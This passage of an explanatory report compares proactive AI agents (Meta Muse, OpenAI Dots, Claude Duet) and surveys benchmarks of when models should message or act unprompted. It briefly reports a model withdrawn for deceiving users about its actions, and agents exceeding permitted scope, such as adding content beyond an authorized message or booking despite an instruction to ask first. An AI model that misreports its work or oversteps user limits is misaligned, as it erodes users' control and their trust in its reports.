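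A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine and controls what leaves the machine. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user for approval. Muse checks with the user about actions such as emails and purchases. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that such agents can access emails, logins and calendar events. Meta says that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it.

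Meta lets Muse carry out less sensitive tasks that the user has already authorized without asking for approval each time. Its executives argued that people who have to approve every small action start doing so reflexively, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Horvitz's framework shows why reflexive approval is a problem. In the earlier example, the right choice was worth 1, the wrong choice 0, and asking 0.8. If there is a 50% chance that the user wants an action, acting is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should ask. But if the user approves everything without reading it, asking has the same result as acting and also interrupts the user, so it is worth less than 0.5. Asking less often can therefore make sense, if the agent can tell which actions are harmless.

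Muse is free for most uses, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month for people who need more. It has no advertising, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to take a cut of transactions. That gives Meta a reason to prefer suggestions that end in a purchase, like the grocery list. An agent that messages first has more chances to make such suggestions than one that only answers questions.

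### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI announced Dots at DevDay, its developer conference, on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. The user gives a dot a goal, connects apps and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail, as Fried (2026) reported for Axios in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*. Each user starts with one dot.

A dot runs on its own cloud computer with a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's demonstrations, in which a dot helps a user who is working through dinner. The user hadn't set dinner as a goal, but the dot notices the problem, checks the calendar, and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. After the user picks one, the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it.

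When a dot researches something on its own initiative, OpenAI gives it only read-only tools. A wrong guess during this research can therefore lead to a bad suggestion that wastes the user's time, but it can't directly cause the dot to send an email or place an order. For other work, the user can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and can watch and redirect the dot as it goes. Some jobs, such as changing a password, always stay with the user.

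At first, users could reach their dots through ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, with texting to follow, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026). On 28 October, a week after Duet's launch, OpenAI began letting dots text their users first. The feature is in beta for Pro subscribers in the US, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A dot can text only its own user.

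OpenAI offers dots only on paid plans, namely Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise. At launch, it excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The Pro plans are Pro 200, which costs $200 a month, Pro 500, which costs $500, and the smaller Pro 100. For the first month, a dot's work didn't count toward the plan's usage limits. OpenAI's launch entry doesn't include a check interval for dots.

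On the same day, OpenAI announced that an event in a connected app, such as the arrival of an email, could start an automation in ChatGPT. This avoids the trade-off that OpenClaw's users face, because the model can respond soon after something happens and doesn't run when nothing has. However, busy accounts can trigger many runs, and OpenAI caps them at 30 an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks. A user can reduce the number by filtering emails by sender or subject, but has to know in advance which ones matter, and an owner who had forgotten the job candidate probably wouldn't have included that name.

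Early impressions of Dots and Muse differ. Casey Newton of Platformer had a dot named Kicker, which turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about vacation policy. It also helped fill in an insurance form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. After limited testing, he was more impressed with Dots than with the other agents he had tried, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). But Radochia (2026), in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, decided to stick with Muse for now. These are two people's preferences after short trials, and they don't measure how often an agent's first message was worth reading.

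Newton's tasks also show how much users depend on an agent's account of what it has done. The day before DevDay, OpenAI said it had abandoned a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about its actions. OpenAI's executives stressed that Dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. A user who has just asked for work in a chat may check the result, but when an agent starts something by itself, its message may be the only sign that the work exists.

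Other assistants had therefore messaged users unprompted before Duet did, and both the morning brief and the timed check had predecessors. The table below compares these earlier products.

| Product | What starts a run | What it can read | Who decides whether to send a message | What it may do | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks (January 2025) | A time the user sets; later also events in apps | The web; later also connected apps | The user; in later monitoring tasks, the model | Write text at first; later also act in apps, sometimes after approval | ChatGPT could write at a set time without a new prompt |
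| ChatGPT Pulse (September 2025) | A nightly timer | Chats, memory, feedback; optionally Gmail and Google Calendar | Nobody, since it came daily; the model chose the contents | Research and suggest | The user didn't have to name a subject |
| OpenClaw's heartbeat (by January 2026) | A timer, every 30 or 60 minutes by default | Whatever the user has given the agent access to | The model | Use the agent's tools | The model could check and stay silent |
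| Claude Cowork (January 2026, cloud from July) | The user or a schedule | A chosen folder at first; later also connected services | The model, but only about work the user has set | Create and edit files, prepare drafts | It could finish office work, and later do so with the laptop shut |
| Claude Tag (June 2026) | A mention in Slack or a routine | Channels and tools that administrators allow | The model, within the channels it watches | Post in Slack and work in connected tools | A whole team shared one agent and its memory |
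| Muse (September 2026) | A request, a goal or a change it notices; interval undisclosed | Apps the user connects, past conversations | The model; the user can adjust how proactive it is | Browse, send email and buy things, with approval for sensitive actions | A free consumer agent that makes suggestions and can pay |
| Dots (September 2026) | A goal or something it notices; interval undisclosed | More than 4,000 apps, if connected | The model | Read only during its own research; otherwise act within the user's rules | Separate, narrower powers for work the user hasn't requested |

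## Tests of whether language models know when to speak up, 2024 to 2026

In the later products in this comparison, a language model decides whether something is worth a message. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well models make this decision. None of the tests below covers Duet itself, but the newest includes Claude Opus 5.5, the model Duet runs on.

### How such a test works

A test needs a series of events, a point where the model must decide whether to act, and a judgment on that decision. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented people, each with email, a calendar, chats, contacts, a wallet, a database and text files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 400 scenarios about them, and human reviewers checked the scenarios. In each one, four to six events gradually reveal a need, but nobody asks for help. Something may be missing for a planned activity, an activity may be stuck,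 something may be about to go wrong, or an optional benefit may be available.

The model sees events up to a certain point, can search the apps and files, and then either responds or does nothing. The right choice depends on when that point falls. If someone is planning a trip, for example, a reminder about supplies might be useful two days before departure, too early while the dates are undecided, and useless once the person has left. The right choice also depends on what the person allows. The model might have good reason, based on the files, to remind the person to buy supplies, but no permission to buy them itself.

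Pei and colleagues collected 800 responses from each of ten models. For each response, one of 20 human annotators decided whether it was acceptable and, if not, what was wrong with it. The table shows the results for six of the models as percentages of all their responses. A response can be both badly timed and wrong in scope.

| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Too early | Too late | Too little help | Went too far | Acceptable |
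|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 14.6 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 19.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 19.8 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 51.8 |

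Opus 5.5 came second of the ten. It did nothing 254 times, and the annotators agreed with 200 of those decisions. They accepted 358 of its 546 messages and actions, or 66%. Some of the rejected ones came at the right moment but contained too little or did too much, so not all of them were false alarms.

Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. The number of misses can be misleading on its own. Qwen3.8-27B never wrongly stayed silent, but only because it almost never stayed silent, and annotators rejected nearly half of its responses. Pei and colleagues compared Google's two models at 623 moments where the same annotator had rated both. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 29 percentage points, which increased accepted help by 6 percentage points but reduced accepted silence by 21.

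Annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the model had first read something in the database or files, compared with 41% when it hadn't. Part of this gap is because better models look more things up. When the researchers compared reminders at the same point in the same scenario and allowed for differences between models, the gap shrank to 9 percentage points. A quick look at the inbox uses less compute than a thorough check, but it probably leads to worse messages.

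A model can find the right information and still fail to follow it. In one scenario, the stored authorization permitted a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B and Opus 5.5 both found this restriction. Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly those words, but Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator judged that it had gone too far.

### False alarms and misses in other tests

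People have to judge each response in HALO because there are many ways to be helpful. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) avoids this by using a task with a checkable answer. The agent reads a user's chats and has to keep the user's calendar correct without being asked. At each step it gets all the messages from one period and may add, change or delete events. A script determines the correct calendar, and a language model writes the chats to fit the script.

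Li and colleagues calculate two error rates:

- false detection rate = steps where the agent changed something needlessly ÷ all steps where no change was needed
- missed need rate = steps where the agent did nothing although a change was needed ÷ all steps where a change was needed

DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the calendar almost every time it should have left it alone, a false detection rate of 96.5%, and missed 21.9% of needs. Among the models tested without special prompting, GPT-5.1 had the lowest false detection rate, at 24.0%. People doing the same task made no false detections and missed 1.6% of needs. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to first consider whether a response was necessary greatly reduced its false detection rate, though the paper gives the new rate as both 40.8% and 26.5%.

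A typical mistake involved a user called Jerry, who wrote that he wouldn't attend an activity after all. The model should have deleted it from his calendar. Models frequently registered that Jerry wasn't going but didn't account for the calendar being his, so they removed him from the list of participants and left the event in place.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated phone on which one language model plays the user and another the assistant. The assistant sees the user's actions and incoming notifications, and can propose a task, which it carries out if the user accepts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made a proposal in 12.8% of turns, and the simulated user accepted 78.2% of its proposals, the highest share of the seven models. GPT-5 made a proposal in 28.1% of turns, and the user accepted 70.2% of its proposals.

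Even so, Claude achieved the user's goal in only 42.0% of runs. Nathani and colleagues ran each of the 143 tasks four times, and Claude succeeded in all four runs on 18.2% of tasks. Someone who saw an assistant handle one invoice well couldn't assume that it would handle a similar one later.

Tests that feed events to the model one by one can't measure how long an agent would take to notice them. This delay matters because a product that checks accounts every few hours may make the right decision too late. *SentinelBench* (2026) therefore measures reaction time and resource use as well as success in 100 monitoring tasks, set in simulated environments such as email, calendars and financial sites. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) runs for about 30 simulated days and includes changes that produce no notification, so an agent only discovers them in time if it checks again unprompted.

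### Have models improved since 2024?

Early tests used much simpler scenarios. For *Proactive Agent* (2024), Lu, Yang and colleagues recorded what people did on their computers while coding, writing and going about daily life, and turned the recordings into a test of 233 events. After each event, a model could suggest a task or suggest nothing. The best F1 score was 66.47%, from a small model the researchers had trained for the purpose. F1 combines the share of suggestions that are right with the share of needs the model finds, and is high only when both are high.

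Lu and colleagues also found that a general-purpose model can be a poor judge of such suggestions. Three people labelled each suggestion in a separate set, and GPT-4o disagreed every time they thought an offer of help was unnecessary. The researchers therefore trained their own judge, which matched the human majority in 91.67% of 120 cases.

*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) tested whether agents could find a problem nobody had pointed out in a collection of documents and choose an action to resolve it. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, completed the whole process in 40% of cases.

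Opus 5.5's 70% in HALO isn't directly comparable with either result, since the tasks and scoring are different. Comparisons within one test are more informative. In HALO, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly because it was better at doing nothing when no action was needed. This suggests that Google's models, at least, have become better at restraint. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored low despite also being recent.

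Models still do poorly in longer tests. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) simulated seven to ten days of a user's life, and the agent had to work out the user's preferences from earlier conversations. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, scored 65.1 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work, the best of nine models. But it correctly put urgent work first and postponed the rest only 51.7% of the time, and the other models did so less than 20% of the time. Opus 5's choice between preparing something quietly, suggesting it and carrying it out matched the user's preference in 52.4% of cases. The models did these runs without extended reasoning. Turning it on for GPT-5.6 Sol improved its work but hardly improved how well its choices matched the user's preferences.

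### Why most alerts can be false even when the model is accurate

Suppose 100 items a day reach a user's accounts and 3 of them need the user. A model catches 90% of those 3 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 97. On average it sends

0.90 × 3 = 2.7 useful alerts and 0.05 × 97 = 4.85 false alarms.

Only 2.7 of 7.55 alerts, about 36%, are useful, though the model judges roughly 95% of all items correctly. This is an example of the base-rate problem, because few items matter and a small error rate on the many unimportant ones produces more false alerts than useful ones.

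For 80% of its alerts to be useful, the model can send only one false alarm for every four useful alerts. At 2.7 useful alerts a day, that is 2.7 ÷ 4 = 0.675 false alarms a day, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% of the unimportant items to 0.675 ÷ 97 ≈ 0.7%. Catching all 3 important items while still flagging 5% of the rest would only raise the share of useful alerts from 36% to 38%.

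| Share of unimportant items flagged | False alarms a day | Useful alerts a day | Useful share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 23.3 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 5% | 4.85 | 2.7 | 36% |
| 2% | 1.94 | 2.7 | 58% |
| 1% | 0.97 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 0.7% | 0.68 | 2.7 | 80% |

The first row uses GPT-5.1's false detection rate in ProEvent, which applies to batches of chat messages, not single emails. The row is therefore only an illustration, but it shows that a fairly good test result can still mean far too many alerts. Whether 80% is the right target depends on the alerting threshold discussed earlier.

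A test can hide the problem by including too many important items. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and asked models to predict when the person would turn to an AI tool. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 81% of those moments, and 61% of the moments it flagged were correct. Its overall accuracy was 64%. Together, these figures imply that the person sought help in about half the moments tested, so an assistant that always offered help would have been right about half the time.

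The same figures imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged about 52% of the moments when no help was wanted. At that rate, the user with 100 items a day would get about 51 false alarms and 2.4 useful alerts. But Tang and colleagues chose moments that resembled those when people sought help, while an ordinary inbox is full of newsletters and receipts that are much easier to dismiss. In the simulated phone test by Nathani and colleagues, adding up to six irrelevant notifications a minute didn't make models propose tasks more often. The false-alarm rate should be lower in a real inbox than in a test made of hard cases, but it has to be very much lower for most alerts to be useful.

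The problem gets worse when the model has to decide repeatedly. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tested models on continuous first-person video. The models caught up to 79.5% of the moments that called for a notification, but for nearly all the models, fewer than one in ten notifications was correct. Periodic checks carry a milder version of this risk. If a model judged the same unimportant email five times a day, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the email would have a 23% chance of causing at least one false alarm. In practice the risk would be lower because the model would often repeat its earlier judgment, and an agent that remembers what it has already dismissed can avoid most of the risk.

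*PRISM* (2026) applies a threshold much like Horvitz's to language models and uses slower reasoning for only some decisions. In experiments, it produced fewer false alarms than simpler methods while catching the same share of needs.

### What helps and what disrupts

Programmers were among the first people to try such assistants in experiments. *Need Help?* (Chen et al., 2024) compared several versions of a proactive coding assistant with one that wasn't proactive. One version waited less time before offering suggestions, so it showed far more of them. The frequent suggestions distracted participants, who generally didn't prefer that version to the non-proactive assistant. They did prefer the proactive assistant when it made suggestions less often, with or without a preview of the changed code.

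Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, studied when an assistant should take the initiative. In the 398 cases they recorded, programmers used the help or replied 212 times (53%), were disrupted 48 times (12%), and ignored or didn't notice the assistant 138 times (35%). If ignored and unnoticed messages count as neither useful nor harmful, useful messages outnumbered disruptive ones by more than four to one.

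Engagement was highest after a programmer had changed several lines at once (73%), written a comment in the code (69%) or run the program (67%). At such moments people have often just finished a step or written down what they want to do next. People ignored about half of the messages sent after they finished a block of code, though that looks like a similar break. The assistant often had nothing to add at these moments and wrote only to acknowledge the finished code and ask whether the programmer needed anything else.

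The assistant also sometimes misread programmers' comments, because some programmers wrote them as instructions to the assistant and others as notes to themselves. An office agent faces the same difficulty with starred emails, since one person might star an email because it is urgent and another because it is worth keeping.

Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals about a wider range of situations. Participants accepted correct help 26.7% of the time when it would have competed with what the user was already doing. They accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even when it needed corrections in the morning. In another scenario, 64.4% preferred to have the work done overnight even though immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and wouldn't interfere with any deadline. These results are encouraging for a product with a morning brief, but participants were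 judging written scenarios and may have been more patient about corrections because they didn't have to make them.

When an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and it rose by only 1.27 when the agent changed back. In one scenario, the user of a language-class app tells the agent always to ask before it books a review session. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it books a session and only then reports it. The session fits the calendar and nothing goes wrong.

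Language models acting as judges were much more lenient, giving Opus 5 high marks for trustworthiness even though it often did more than the user wanted, or less. A company that tuned its assistant on such scores could end up with an agent that users find presumptuous, even though other models rate it as trustworthy.

### From a test to a real inbox

To know whether an alert was useful, someone has to decide what the user needed. The tests do this in very different ways.

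| Test | Where the events come from | Who decides what was needed | What the model knows about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Invented scenarios | 20 annotators | Invented records, but no earlier contact |
| Li and colleagues | Invented chats | The script behind the chats | The current calendar |
| Nathani and colleagues | A simulated phone | A language model playing the user | Apps and earlier turns in the same session |
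| Oh and colleagues | Simulated weeks | Preset preferences, rules and model judges | Several days of simulated contact |
| Tang and colleagues | Real computer use | The moments when people turned to an AI tool | The last five minutes; in some runs, older habits |

Labels taken from real behaviour can miss moments when people need help but don't know it, which matters for an agent like Duet. The recordings by Tang and colleagues show when people knew they wanted help. The café owner who has forgotten the job candidate wouldn't turn to an AI tool, so the recording would label that moment as one where no help was needed. A model that reminded the owner of the 6 p.m. deadline would be marked as raising a false alarm.

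Asking outsiders has a different problem, because the text of an email apparently doesn't settle whether its recipient should answer it. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) labelled 231 of his own emails in Italian and English, starting from labels that models had proposed. Two other people labelled 60 of them without seeing his answers. They agreed closely with Lucca on the type of each email, but hardly more than chance would predict on whether it needed a reply, with scores of 0.15 and 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lucca thought 18 of the 60 needed a reply, and the other two thought only 5 did.

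The HALO annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, and Pei and colleagues caution that a borderline message may be useful to one person and intrusive to another. A score like Opus 5.5's 70% is therefore a limited guide to how well the model would judge what any one user wants. They also note that their scenarios aren't meant to show how often each kind of need comes up in everyday life, so HALO can't be used to estimate how many of Duet's alerts would be useful on a normal day.

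Results from Lucca's inbox give some idea of the errors to expect, though they come from a much weaker model than Opus 5.5. Google's Gemma 4 26B ignored only 3 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task. But it found only 5 of the 20 emails that called for a task, and it created 19 useless tasks from the other 211 emails, a false-alarm rate of 9%. A simple statistical classifier trained on Lucca's own labels also found 5 of the 20 and created only 2 useless tasks. However, it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, so it avoided useless tasks partly by ignoring more emails that needed attention.

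The classifier's success also shows how much a history with the user can help. It had learned Lucca's habits from about 200 emails, while the language models saw each email with no history. When Gemma had to guess from one email whether the sender was a client, a supplier or a relative, it was right 60% of the time. Copying the answer from another email by the same sender was right 98.6% of the time, but this was possible for only 63% of the emails. In the study by Tang and colleagues, giving models an organised record of a user's past behaviour raised their average accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1%.

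A longer history can also cause errors, for example when an agent follows a standing instruction that has expired. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found hardly any tests of whether an agent can tell when it no longer has permission to act on something it remembers. An agent might also do better after its first week in a new inbox if it stops sending the kind of message its user keeps ignoring, but most of the tests here start afresh each time, so they can't show whether it does.

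## How Duet's morning brief and periodic checks work

Duet has to judge what needs its user's attention when it writes the morning brief and at each periodic check. Anthropic's announcement describes this process in two sentences. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) adds that, according to the company, Duet also writes to the user when it has finished a task or needs an answer.

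A user who wanted to predict when Duet will write would need to know much more:

| Step | What Anthropic discloses | Apparently undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Morning look through the apps | It happens daily and covers the connected apps | When it starts, how far back it reads, whether it opens attachments |
| Choice and order of items | Duet picks the most important ones | What counts as important, how many items fit, what decides the order |
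| Next steps | Duet drafts them | Which items get a draft, and how much work Duet puts into each |
| Periodic checks | They run every few hours | The exact interval, and whether they continue at night |
| Decision to write | Duet writes only if something needs the user | How Duet decides, and what becomes of items it holds back |

Anthropic may have no detailed rule to disclose. If Duet works like OpenClaw's heartbeat, most of the decision depends on how Claude Opus 5.5 interprets a few sentences of instructions, and even Anthropic would have to run Duet on many inboxes to find out what it does.

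### Anthropic's example of a brief

The sample brief on Anthropic's product page is for the owner of the invented café company. Anthropic wrote it as an illustration. One of Duet's follow-up messages puts the opening of a new café on 14 November, 26 days away, so the brief belongs to Monday 19 October. Its five items come in this order:

| Item | What Duet noticed | What Duet prepared | What the owner still has to do |
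|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Jenn, a job candidate, has another offer that expires at 6 p.m. | Slots today for all 3 finalists, with invitations ready | Meet the finalists and decide before 6 p.m. |
| Northfield | The client changed the $410,000 renewal and wants 60 days to pay | A summary of the changes | Accept, refuse or negotiate |
| Chicago location | It opens on 14 November and needs a health permit | The completed county form | Approve the form and the $640 fee |
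| Series A (a round of venture capital) | The investment firm Harbor meets on Thursday at 10 | A presentation with third-quarter figures | Look at 2 slides |
| Customers | 27 delivery orders went wrong at the weekend, 19 of them from Valencia, apparently one of the cafés | Draft refunds | Approve the refunds and find out what went wrong |

The brief is about 75 words long and takes perhaps 20 seconds to read, so the cost of the interruption, *c* in Horvitz's terms, is tiny. The owner still has much more work to do afterward, including three interviews and a decision about a large contract. Duet saves the owner the time it would take to find these matters and prepare them.

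The brief is so short that some of it is ambiguous. Duet writes that it has booked the finalists for today and that the invitations are ready. If the invitations haven't gone out, it isn't clear whether the finalists know about their interviews or whether Duet has only reserved time in the owner's calendar. The owner would want to know which, since the deadline is 6 p.m., and can ask in the same thread, where the brief, follow-up questions and finished work all appear.

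### How Duet might choose and order the items

Duet organizes its sample brief by topic, and one item can combine information from several apps. For instance, the item on hiring uses Jenn's deadline, which presumably came by email, and the free times in the owner's calendar.

In a different, older example from Anthropic, *build a daily briefing across your tools*, a user asks Claude for a briefing based on Slack and the note-taking app Notion. Claude sorts the results into alerts from dashboards, threads where the user is needed, and tasks due that week. It also explains why it included some items. For example, a colleague named Lisa tagged the user in a thread about a vendor contract, and a discussion about headcount relates to the user's hiring request, although nobody tagged the user there.

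Duet's sample brief contains no such reasons. They would make the brief longer but help the user catch mistakes. If the brief added that Jenn had mentioned the 6 p.m. deadline in an email on Friday, a user who had spoken to her on Saturday would see that the information might be out of date.

The ranking rule is hard to infer from the order of the five items. Hiring comes first, which makes sense because its deadline is that evening. But Northfield, which has no date, comes second, ahead of the permit, which Duet's follow-up lists as needing the owner that day. Duet might be sorting by money after the first item, but the Series A round comes fourth, and it would probably bring in more than $410,000.

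The order matters most to someone who reads only the beginning. An owner who read the first two items on the way to an interview would learn about a contract that can probably wait a day but miss a permit that Duet proposes to deal with now. Horvitz and colleagues' reasoning implies that the brief should start with whatever loses value fastest. The refunds might move up as well, since 27 customers are waiting for their money.

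### What a short brief leaves out

The brief lists only one task for the owner on the funding round, which is to look at two slides. When the owner turns to the round, Duet adds that 3 of the 26 documents are missing from the data room, the online folder where investors examine a company's records. Duet can fetch two of them, a list of shareholders and the Chicago lease, and does so when the owner agrees. The third, the minutes of a board meeting, needs the owner's sign-off.

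An owner who corrected the slides and asked nothing further would therefore not have heard about the minutes. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because Duet could still bring them up on Tuesday, before the investors meet on Thursday. But even in Anthropic's example, the owner can't treat the brief as a complete list of what needs attention.

The Chicago item leaves out much more. Duet has made a checklist of 41 tasks from the company's last two openings. It considers 33 done or on track, is watching 7, and needs the owner for 1, which is the only one in the brief. This makes the brief useful, provided Duet is right about the other 40. If it had a 1% chance of wrongly clearing each of them, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 33%. The owner can ask for the full checklist, but the brief doesn't show which tasks Duet was less sure about.

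### The drafts

Duet can do much more for an item than read email. For the investor meeting, it has rebuilt a 12-slide presentation, read the biographies of all six Harbor partners, and looked at the firm's last three investments in consumer companies. It expects questions about how quickly a café earns back its cost and how many subscribers cancel, and it has drafted answers from the company's figures. The notes take two minutes to read.

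The presentation is marked 5:48 a.m. and the notes 5:52 a.m., which suggests Duet does this work before the owner wakes up. The example doesn't show whether the owner had asked for the work the day before. EconoTimes reports that Duet can draft email replies and pick up unfinished tasks, so some of the drafts in a brief may continue work the user began.

Work done in advance can also turn out to be useless. If the owner had already decided to postpone the investor meeting, the presentation and notes would be wasted, and Duet would have less of the allowance left for that week's checks.

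### From the brief to the next message

After the brief, Duet sends nothing more until a check turns up something to report. At each check it presumably looks at what has changed, compares this with what it already knows, and either writes immediately, keeps the item for later or ignores it. Anthropic doesn't say where Duet puts items that can wait, but the next morning's brief would be the obvious place.

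Keeping items for later is difficult because they can become urgent without any new email. If a landlord writes on Monday afternoon asking for a signature by Friday, Duet would be right to stay silent on Monday. But it would miss the deadline if it never looked at the email again. Duet therefore has to reconsider old items as well as new ones, so each check takes more work.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, Claude Tag, the company's agent for Slack, used to rely on a small classifier that looked at each new message by itself and decided whether Claude should act. Anthropic gives the example of two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are working on the same bug. Priya has a theory and Devon has the evidence, but neither has time to check the theory and neither asks for help. No single message gives Claude a reason to act, but together the messages show a useful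 piece of work that nobody is doing.

Anthropic removed the classifier, and Claude now considers the whole channel before choosing among four actions, including a short reply and deeper work in a separate thread. Claude should reply only if the answer is short, verifiable, and not already known to people in the channel.

There seems to be no similar account for Duet, but the espresso machine's delay in the café example requires this kind of judgment. Duet calls the new installation date of 10 November tight but workable, which it can only know by comparing the date with the opening four days later. A classifier that saw only the supplier's email couldn't tell a harmless delay from one that would ruin the opening.

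Duet could also use a condition like Claude Tag's, that the people in a channel don't already know the answer, though an inbox often doesn't show what its owner has settled by phone.

### Why the checks aren't continuous

Every check runs the model and counts toward the subscriber's ordinary usage limits. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic explained that more frequent checks would use up the allowance faster. Larger assignments also need more steps and more computing, which leaves less of the allowance for ordinary chats.

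Paid plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, which apply at the same time and are shared across all of Claude's products, according to Anthropic's help page on usage. How much a task uses depends on its length and complexity, the model, the features and the effort setting. Anthropic warns that connectors use a lot of tokens, and Duet can hardly do anything without them. Duet also runs on Opus 5.5, which always reasons before it answers, though a lower effort setting reduces how much it reasons.

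Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how much of the weekly limit one check uses. If each check used 0.2%, for example, checking every four hours would mean 42 checks a week and use 8.4% of the limit. Checking every 30 minutes would mean 336 checks and use about 67%, leaving the subscriber only a third for everything else.

The real increase would probably be less than eightfold, since there is less new email to read after 30 minutes than after four hours. But on every run, however little has happened, the model has to read its instructions, the list of available tools and whatever it needs to know about the user. Truly continuous checking would consist almost entirely of this repeated reading.

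It would be cheaper to have a small model check new messages every few minutes and start Opus 5.5 only when something seems important. The classifier that Anthropic removed from Claude Tag did roughly this job, but it couldn't connect one message with another. With a similar model, Duet would react faster to obviously urgent emails but would still need the slower checks for everything else.

### When the allowance runs out

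Under the general rule on Anthropic's help page, subscribers who reach a limit can wait until it resets or move to a larger plan. If they have enabled usage credits, which they buy separately, their work continues using those credits. The page doesn't mention Duet, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have said elsewhere whether the brief and the checks stop when a subscriber reaches a limit.

If they do stop, heavy use of Claude in the morning could delay a warning in the afternoon. For example, Duet might check at 8 a.m., noon and 4 p.m., and the owner's five-hour period might also start at 8. If the owner reaches the limit at 11 while working on a sales forecast with Claude, nothing runs until 1 p.m. Duet skips the noon check and doesn't find an email that arrived at 10 until 4 p.m., after six hours instead of two. If that email is the one about Jenn's other offer, the owner has two hours left.

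The weekly limit could cause a longer gap. It resets at a fixed time, so a subscriber who reached it two days before the reset might get no briefs or checks for those two days. Usage credits would prevent the gap, but then Duet would presumably spend the subscriber's money on background checks while the subscriber wasn't using Claude.

The user might not notice either problem, because Duet also sends nothing when nothing needs attention. Subscribers can look up their remaining allowance in Claude's settings, but then they have to remember to monitor the assistant again. A fixed message saying that the checks had stopped would solve this, and the software could send it without running the model. Anthropic hasn't said whether Duet sends one.

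### How long an item waits

Even if Duet's judgment is perfect, it can be late by up to the interval between checks. Anthropic has said only that the checks happen "every few hours", so the four-hour interval used here is an assumption.

If an item arrives at a random moment between two checks that are *T* hours apart, its wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. On average it waits *T*/2, which is two hours if *T* is four. If the item needs an answer within *d* hours, and *d* is less than *T*, then Duet sees it too late in

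(*T* − *d*)/*T*

of cases. For an item that needs an answer within one hour, this is (4 − 1)/4, or 75%.

| Time between checks | Checks a day | Average wait | Seen too late if due within 1 hour | Seen too late if due within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 1 hour | 50% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 hours | 75% | 25% |
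| 6 hours | 4 | 3 hours | 83% | 50% |

If Duet checked every four hours and Jenn's email arrived at 10 a.m., Duet would find it by 2 p.m., leaving the owner at least four hours to respond before the 6 p.m. deadline. If the email arrived at 3 p.m., there would be a 25% chance that Duet found it only after the offer had expired.

These figures are slightly optimistic because the user also needs time to see the message and answer it. If that takes 20 minutes, Duet has to find a one-hour item within 40 minutes. Checks every four hours would then be too late 83% of the time. Hourly checks, which look sufficient in the table, would be too late 33% of the time. Checks every 30 minutes would still be fast enough.

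The formula also assumes that emails arrive independently of the checks. If Duet always checked at 8 a.m. and noon, and the owner's clients tended to write at 9, their emails would usually wait about three hours. If Duet moved one of those checks to 10, it would find the emails much sooner without using more of the allowance.

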